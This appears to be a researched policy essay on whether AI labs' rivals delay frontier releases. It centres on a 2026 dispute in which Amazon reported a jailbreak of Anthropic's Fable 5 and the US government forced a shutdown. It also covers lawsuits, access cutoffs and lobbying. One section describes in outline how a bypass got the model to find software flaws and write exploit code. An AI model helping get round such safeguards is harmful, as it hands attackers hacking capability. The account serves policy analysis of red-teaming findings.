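Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. That day it also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

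Researchers at Amazon tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call already scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks on banks. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other labs.

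Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, while GeekWire counts Amazon as one of the five. Neither outlet names the others or describes their complaints, so Anthropic's closest competitors may or may not have been among them.

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The company needed government approval before it could supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and faced criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

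US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive didn't mention.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers had gone without Fable for nearly 19 of its first 22 days.

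### How serious the jailbreak was

Fable's safeguards should have stopped it from looking for security flaws in software, but Amazon's researchers found a way of asking that got past them. The model then identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic called this a narrow bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that every lab's safeguards were vulnerable to narrower ones. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new model releases would essentially stop.

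The company later tested older models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used software with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Getting a result took several manual steps. She considered the requests ordinary defensive work and thought Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at repairing software.

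Moussouris is the best independent witness, although Anthropic chose her. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. Another security specialist, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the information in Amazon's report was "still a long way from dangerous". More than 40 security leaders signed an open letter making the same case, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence than that many signatures would normally be, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues hadn't read the report.

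Her claim that nobody could usefully fix the problem was too strong. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. She was right about the drawback, since the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. They may also have had information that Moussouris lacked. Nolan noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that, according to Semafor, the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would help explain the hurry. But Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised it in their conversations.

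### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, gave the administration's version the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

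The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The source at Anthropic said the company first heard of a national security threat on the 1 p.m. call. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the directive arrived almost three hours later, so even by the source's account, Anthropic had more than 90 minutes to change its mind.

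In both versions, Amodei wouldn't withdraw Fable. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and Politico reported that Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision. Whether he refused to fix the fault is less certain. A lab can't train and test a new filter in an afternoon, and according to some press accounts, officials asked for guardrails that nobody could ever bypass, which no lab knows how to build.

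Amazon's spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details. The statement suggests, but doesn't confirm, that officials had asked for Amazon's opinion. A source familiar with the discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but Herrera and Nolan's two sources said that Jassy brought the subject up himself.

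Both accounts could be true if one official had asked Amazon to look at Fable and Jassy later mentioned the results to others. Whether Amazon was asked matters because a company that volunteers a complaint has chosen to make trouble for a competitor, while a company answering the government's question could avoid doing so only by hiding what it had found.

### The quarrels that came before

Anthropic had been fighting with the administration for months before Amazon found anything. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given to an American business. Defence contractors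 could no longer use the models in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The published accounts describe this as a dispute between a customer and a supplier, with no competitor involved. The dispute might still explain why the June directive was so severe. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

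Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Reuters reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had been improving. Anthropic had also consulted security agencies about which organisations should receive Mythos. If officials had simply wanted revenge for the contract dispute, they could have acted months earlier.

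A newer dispute, over who could use Mythos, fits the timing better. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get the model. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

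The Post reported that this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Wired's sources described a similar order of events. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, the dispute over SK Telecom came first and Amazon's warning made it worse.

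### Whether the warning caused the shutdown

Under the test from the beginning, a rival must have acted, someone with power over the release must have responded, and the date must have changed from what it would have been. Amazon certainly acted, even if officials had asked it to.

The evidence that officials responded is unusually good, because the two sides agree about it. Anthropic wrote that the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report, and Sacks said that the partner's jailbreak had led to the demand. The sequence took about a day. But Amazon's warning wasn't enough by itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. The source may have been defending the administration, but the government did ask Anthropic to withdraw the model before using its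 legal powers.

It is harder to say how long Fable would have stayed on sale without the warning. Officials knew about the launch and let it go ahead, and by 9 June the NSA hadn't obtained the controls it wanted, though it was presumably still trying. Amazon's report probably gave the officials who already wanted controls an argument that persuaded the others. If so, the warning explains why Fable went off sale on 12 June, but the government might have restricted it later in the summer anyway.

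### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source in the article said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

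OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the company said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

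| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after general release | Before release |
| How it intervened | Export-control directive with penalties | Request, which OpenAI called voluntary |
| Reason given | A jailbreak that threatened national security | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Warnings from other companies | Amazon and several others | None in the press accounts |
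| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time without general access | Nearly 19 days | 13 days from the limited launch |

The press accounts of GPT-5.6 mention no complaint from a rival. This suggests that by late June officials were willing to restrict a model because of its abilities alone, which makes it more likely that they would eventually have restricted Fable too. When the government shut Fable down, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

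The comparison has weaknesses. The government restricted GPT-5.6 after it had acted against Fable, and it would have had difficulty letting OpenAI launch a similar model freely while Anthropic's was offline. Amazon's warning may therefore have contributed to both cases, although OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so they were interested in it before the warning. Jassy had also told Bessent he was worried about every lab's models. Reporters learned of the calls about Fable only because people leaked them, so a similar call about GPT-5.6 could have stayed secret.

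The effect of Amazon's warning depends on what officials would have done without it. If they would have left Fable alone, the warning accounts for all 19 days that customers lost. If they would have waited until late June and then limited Fable for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, it accounts for only about six. The 13 days may overstate how long the limits delayed GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the general launch, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

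Officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI had better relations with the administration, and Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week after the directive. But OpenAI had also agreed to what officials asked, which is easier for a lab to do before it launches a model than when customers are already using it.

### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add as much as $20 billion, GeekWire reported. A company filing in April put Amazon's stake at $74.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but that figure valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By the time of the shutdown, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. INDmoney, an investment site, reports that Amazon's accounts showed a stake of $190.4 billion in June, close to a fifth of Anthropic's value at the shutdown. The Miami Herald gives a lower estimate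 of $135 billion to $160 billion.

At the June figure, Amazon would lose about $1.9 billion on paper for every 1% that the shutdown took off Anthropic's value. Amazon also lost business directly. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, and Amazon's cloud service sells access to those models, so Amazon couldn't sell Fable while it was offline.

Amazon's possible gains are much harder to estimate. It makes its own models and sells OpenAI's, so it could offer a replacement to some of the customers who had lost Fable. It might also have earned some goodwill from officials. But to come out ahead, it would have needed to gain more than it lost on its stake in Anthropic, and those customers could easily switch to an older Claude model or go straight to OpenAI. It would therefore have been strange for Amazon to try to cripple a company it owned so much of.

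That argument assumes Jassy knew what would happen. No government had ever pulled a commercial AI model this way, and he may have expected officials only to ask for a fix. If so, he would not have foreseen a large loss or gain, and we can infer little about his motive from the size of the stake. Herrera and Nolan think it is unclear whether he expected export controls, but almost certain that he knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration.

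Jassy's conduct mostly suggests that he was worried about security. Amazon told Anthropic first, and he raised the same concern about models from other labs, presumably including the OpenAI models that Amazon sells. Amazon's cloud customers would also suffer if attackers got better tools. But Fable had been out for only two days when he spoke to officials, so Anthropic had little time to respond. Security researchers usually give a developer longer before they tell anyone else, although telling a government is less risky than publishing.

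Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it couldn't have used them to stop or change the release. An investor without votes can complain to the company or the authorities if it thinks a product is dangerous, and Amazon did both. It later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

Other companies benefited from the shutdown without owning a large part of Anthropic. Cohere, for example, gained customers, though that doesn't show it was one of the callers. A direct competitor with no stake in Anthropic would have had a stronger commercial reason to call than Amazon had, but it isn't clear from the reports whether one did.

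### What the new testing rules change for rivals

Trump signed an executive order on testing a week before Anthropic launched Fable, but it gave agencies 60 days to design the procedure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The voluntary 30-day review applies to these models, and the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that get them next.

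Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day review instead of the 90 days in the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). If industry pressure cut the review to 30 days, it shortened the possible wait for every lab's most capable models by two months, a far larger effect than Amazon's warning had on Fable. But it gave no lab an obvious advantage over the others.

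The order says it creates no compulsory licence, but that assurance covers only the section on testing, and elsewhere the order leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue a directive against Anthropic. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because the rules it relied on weren't written for models that people use over the internet.

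On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, but decided not to publish it. According to the people who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework exempts open-weight models and covers closed ones that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Various officials carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

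A company that wants to delay a competitor could exploit several of these rules. Vague definitions leave officials room to be persuaded, and a company that fails to persuade one official can try another. The competitor may never learn which argument worked. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics of the earlier, improvised system had already warned that a process without published criteria or appeals invites discrimination.

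The timing of the review also makes a delay more harmful to a lab, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Engineers could keep working on an early version during the review, but every extra day spent reviewing a finished model is a day of lost sales. The lab may not be able to use the model internally either, because the framework limits employees' access during the review, as Nolan noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). That would most hurt a lab that relies on its newest model for research.

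Trusted partners may also be competitors. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12 organisations to receive Mythos, and both also build models. Birch, the invented lab, found a jailbreak in Alder's model while it had early access as a customer. Under the order, it could get early access as a trusted partner instead, and report a fault before Alder had any public users. Officials would find it easier to ask for a few more weeks at that stage than to withdraw a model that people already depend on.

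Other parts of the new system protect the lab. Officials will have tested the model before any partner sees it, so they can compare a rival's claim with their own results. This protection is only partial, since the government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The review is voluntary and limited to 30 days, but the press accounts don't suggest that completing it protects a lab from export controls afterwards. Companies that weren't at the briefing may decline to take part because they know too little about the system, people in the industry told Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

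A common scale for jailbreaks would make a weak complaint easier to dismiss. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the shutdown. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

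If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first point, because older models could do the same things. But the companies drafting the scale sell competing models, so each has a commercial interest in which faults a lab can fix quietly and which ones take its product off the market.

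## Do public attacks, lawsuits and refused access delay rivals?

Since 2023, rivals have publicly attacked AI labs, sued them and stopped selling them things they needed, but there is little evidence that this has changed the release date of a frontier model. Most attacks are public and mainly reach customers, journalists and the lab's own staff, none of whom can order a delay. Amazon, however, took its complaint about Fable 5 to officials who could order Anthropic to act.

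### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month. He announced it in July.

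A pause would have helped xAI catch up. OpenAI would have had to wait while Musk hired engineers and bought chips, and xAI was too far behind GPT-4 for the limit to affect it. xAI released its first Grok model that November. But Musk had warned about AI for years before he had a lab to promote, and thousands of people with no AI company signed the same letter, so his signature could reflect either concern about AI or an interest in slowing OpenAI.

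OpenAI didn't agree to a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. The company kept releasing products based on GPT-4, including a phone app in May, voice and image features in September, and the cheaper GPT-4 Turbo in November. GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025.

For six months, OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked, but Altman didn't give the letter as the reason. If the company hadn't planned to start training a successor that spring, the letter didn't change its schedule.

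### Musk's lawsuits

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company and its leaders in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He accused them of breaking OpenAI's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

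None of these demands would have directly delayed a model. But OpenAI argued that it needed a for-profit structure to pay for its research and computing power, so losing the case could have slowed its later models. Musk's best chance of a quick effect was the preliminary injunction he requested in November 2024, which would have stopped OpenAI from restructuring before the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request, saying his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch.

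The trial began in late April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Decoder noted that the verdict form covered only the time limits, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal.

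Almost 27 months passed between Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI and the verdict. In that time OpenAI released GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the last in the month the trial opened. The case must have taken up some of OpenAI executives' time, but nobody has identified a model release that it delayed.

Musk's companies have also brought two other cases against OpenAI, and OpenAI has made claims of its own:

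| Case | Accusation | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI and its leaders | They abandoned the company's charitable mission | Musk lost in May 2026 and said he would appeal |
| OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk | He used bad-faith tactics to slow OpenAI for his own benefit | The May verdict didn't decide them |
| xAI against OpenAI | OpenAI obtained trade secrets through former xAI employees | The judge dismissed the case in June 2026 |
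| xAI against Apple and OpenAI | Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law | Apple settled in September 2026, and the claims against OpenAI continued |

The trade-secrets case failed because xAI couldn't plausibly show that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The judge had already dismissed an earlier version, and this time she didn't let xAI try again. OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay $1 million towards OpenAI's legal fees, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). In the antitrust case, OpenAI demanded to see the terms of Apple's settlement, arguing that they might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

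OpenAI's counterclaims are the most relevant of these cases because the company accuses Musk of deliberately trying to slow a competitor. It filed them in April 2025, two months after Musk led a $97.4 billion offer for control of OpenAI. The company called that offer a sham. Musk had a competing business to protect, xAI. When asked during the trial whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, he answered "Partly".

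A motive isn't evidence of a delay, however, and OpenAI hasn't publicly named a model that Musk delayed. To win substantial damages, the company would probably have to explain what his conduct cost it, perhaps using plans and schedules that outsiders normally can't see.

### OpenAI's remarks about Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, Altman called its presentation of the model fear-based marketing. He didn't ask Anthropic to delay the release. If anything, his criticism put pressure on the company to release Mythos sooner, because it is harder to accuse a lab of exaggerating a model's danger if it sells the model to everyone.

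Anthropic kept the restriction until its new safeguards were ready in June, and there is no sign that Altman's remark shortened the wait.

Within weeks, OpenAI restricted a model of its own, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer limits on security work) only to vetted defenders. That summer it also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and slowed work on Astra.

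These decisions make Altman's criticism look opportunistic, but the two companies' policies differed. OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only the more permissive version, whereas Anthropic at first held back Mythos altogether. Altman could also say that he objected to Anthropic's publicity, not its caution.

Mythos probably affected OpenAI's releases more than Altman's remarks affected Anthropic's. Anthropic built Mythos and described it as dangerous, which helped create, intentionally or not, the "Mythos-like" standard that officials then applied to GPT-5.6.

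### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They also said the company had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests.

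Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, says the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The centre said only that it had "joined" the coalition, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin's description seems right, because the statement's website gives the centre's email addresses for all enquiries.

The website named about 90 signers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Frank reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. Some of the named signers want AI development to stop, and others want it to go as fast as possible.

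None of them gave OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as a current employer, but several had connections to the industry:

- Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another company, River AI.
- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and could lose business if the government restricted them.
- Gretchen Krueger used to be a researcher at OpenAI.
- Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. xAI named him as an adviser when it launched in 2023, and he took a token salary of one dollar and no shares.

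Wolf has the clearest commercial interest, because Anthropic has campaigned against Chinese open-weight models. Hendrycks has a connection to xAI, but he held no shares, so he had little to gain financially from harming Anthropic.

Most of the others are critics without a commercial interest, so they aren't rivals. A Harvard psychologist, for example, wouldn't gain customers if Claude were released late. Even if the statement had delayed a model, that would have shown that public criticism can delay a release, not that competitors use it successfully.

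The signers urged people to reject what they called Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they didn't ask the company to postpone a particular model or the share offering. The offering went ahead the next day. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Large investors usually place their orders before the last day, so the appeal was well timed to attract publicity but too late to have much chance of stopping the sale. The offering's success therefore doesn't show that investors considered the criticism and rejected it.

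On 30 November, 12 days after the statement, Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in general releases, citing security and safety. Of these public attacks, the statement came closest to a delay, but Anthropic had probably been planning the accompanying staff transfers for longer than 12 days.

The wider criticism behind the statement could still have contributed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Many of the company's employees came from that movement, so its managers have more reason to worry about those critics than about an insult from a competitor.

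### Windsurf

In 2025 Anthropic took action against Windsurf, a company OpenAI intended to buy, and the effect was immediate. Windsurf made a programming assistant that ran on other companies' AI models, and many of its users relied on Claude. By April it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

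Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to several Claude models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that users were frustrated and some left for competing products. The companies hadn't announced a purchase, so Anthropic was acting on press reports.

Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said it was saving its computing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more frankly at a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both reasons could be true, since a company that is short of chips has to turn some customers away and will naturally start with one that its main competitor is about to own.

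Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access because Windsurf competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming assistant. But Anthropic was already selling Claude Code before the reports about OpenAI, when it was still willing to supply Windsurf. The timing suggests that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf mattered more.

In this case, a competitor's action clearly changed a product. Anthropic controlled the access itself, so it didn't need to persuade an official or a judge. Windsurf regained full access in mid-July, after the start-up Cognition bought it, so the interruption lasted about six weeks.

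It is much harder to show that Anthropic slowed OpenAI, since no OpenAI model is known to have been delayed as a result. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf did fall through, but Ramzanali and Rajan attribute that partly to Windsurf's worries about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal. Losing Claude may have made Windsurf less attractive to OpenAI, though OpenAI had its own models and needed Claude less than Windsurf's customers did.

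Anthropic reportedly used a similar tactic in January 2026, when it curtailed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another programming assistant. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was in turn a customer of Anthropic. xAI's engineers may have lost a useful tool, but they could carry on working because xAI had its own model.

Refusing access hurts a rival most when the rival depends on the supplier and can't quickly replace it. According to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to AI models in 2025, and OpenAI received 27%. A small company that builds its product around Claude could lose customers within days if Anthropic cut off its access. A frontier lab would be hurt less because it can use its own models instead.

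Ramzanali and Rajan want a law that would stop labs from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers. Their proposal would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf's access over its connection to OpenAI. One objection is that the law would make a lab help its strongest competitor, possibly while the lab's own customers were waiting for capacity. The proposal needs its exceptions for security risks, but a lab could try to exclude a competitor by calling it a security risk.

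### Why public criticism has had so little effect

One explanation is that labs expect their competitors to attack them. When Altman calls Anthropic's warnings marketing, he reveals nothing new about Mythos and identifies no fault for Anthropic to fix. Amazon's researchers, however, had found a specific jailbreak that officials could ask about. Indifference to criticism is a weaker explanation for the difference, since many executives spend a lot of time answering their critics.

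Another explanation is that customers judge the product rather than the company. An argument about Anthropic's motives gives a software developer little reason to switch to a weaker model. This explanation is less convincing for governments, banks and other cautious customers, who may care about a supplier's reputation. Anthropic believes that a reputation for safety attracts employees and some customers. If so, an attack on that reputation could hurt the company.

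Giving in would also reward the attacker. Suppose a two-week delay to one of Alder's models is worth $10 million to Birch, and complaining costs Birch almost nothing. If Alder delays a launch whenever Birch complains, Birch will complain before every launch. Alder therefore has a reason to ignore Birch even when the complaint is fair.

But Alder could quietly fix the fault, postpone the launch and cite its own test results as the reason. Outsiders would think the attack had failed and the delay was unrelated. The public record could therefore understate rivals' influence, and the more plausible this explanation is, the less we can conclude from the lack of delays publicly linked to rivals.

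A lab has less reason to resist criticism from people who don't compete with it. Anthropic made its hidden restriction on Fable 5 visible within two days of complaints from researchers and commentators. The critics had identified a specific policy that affected paying customers and that Anthropic could change without withdrawing the model. Public criticism can change a product, although here it didn't change the release date.

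### When somebody with power takes up the criticism

Public criticism can also affect a lab later if it persuades someone who can force the lab to act, such as an official who can restrict a model, an investor who can withhold money, or a judge who can issue an order. They may respond to the argument even if they don't trust the company that made it.

OpenAI's restructuring is a partial example. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company gave up its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Musk had been arguing against the plan in court for months. OpenAI still formed a for-profit company in October, with the nonprofit holding 26%, so the criticism changed the terms of the restructuring but didn't prevent it.

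It isn't clear how much of this Musk caused. California's attorney general had declined to join his lawsuit, and twelve former OpenAI employees had raised similar objections in their own filing. The attorneys general also had a legal duty to supervise charities, and they might well have demanded the same changes if Musk had never sued.

The dispute could have delayed OpenAI's models by reducing its funding. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. If Musk had won his injunction and it had lasted past that date, OpenAI might have had less money for chips and taken longer to train some later model. The judge's refusal to grant the injunction removed most of that risk.

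Courts are usually too slow to affect a particular model, which may be obsolete long before a verdict. An injunction is faster, but a company has to persuade a judge that it will suffer harm that money can't repair, and losing customers to a better product is unlikely to be enough.

Officials can act within a day, as they did with Fable 5, so a competitor who wants a delay has the best chance of getting one by persuading them. Months of public criticism might make them more likely to believe a private warning. But the known reasons for their distrust of Anthropic that June were its contract dispute with the Pentagon and its decisions about who could use Mythos, neither of which began with a public attack by another lab.

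## Whom do the rules that large labs lobby for burden?

Large labs have usually asked governments for fewer duties, so much of their lobbying doesn't look like an attempt to use legislation against each other. If they were doing that, the bills they support should contain duties that cost the sponsor little and its rivals a lot. A law can raise the cost of every model a competitor makes and may last for years, whereas a warning to an official can hold up one model for a few weeks.

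The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, compiled the labs' positions up to mid-2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. All three also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and later supported a federal law that would override state laws. Anthropic opposed such a law in 2025. It had at first objected to SB 1047, but after obtaining changes that softened the bill, it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, whose company xAI was behind the leaders at the time, said California should probably pass the bill. The governor vetoed it.

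Blocking a rule gains a lab little ground on competitors, who avoid the same expense, and it certainly doesn't delay their models.

More than 3,500 US federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, according to figures from the consumer group Public Citizen cited in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). That was an increase of 170% in three years. In Europe, the technology industry's lobbying spending reached €151 million, 55% more than in 2021. Both figures cover far more than the frontier labs. Meta, Google and Microsoft still spend the most, although OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly expanded their Washington offices.

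### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is the main exception to the pattern, since it has repeatedly asked for new duties. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal law, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish regular risk reports, protect their models from theft, and hire at least one independent evaluator to review their work. The government could block a dangerous model, and repeated violations would bring rising penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

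These duties would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that few companies meet that test. The spending threshold would also cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales yet, but a company that can spend $1 billion on research can also afford an evaluator.

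After some congressional offices asked what the framework would look like as a bill, Anthropic wrote one and gave it to a few of them. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 37-page draft, which was unfinished. The findings section was empty, and penalties and time limits were blank or in brackets.

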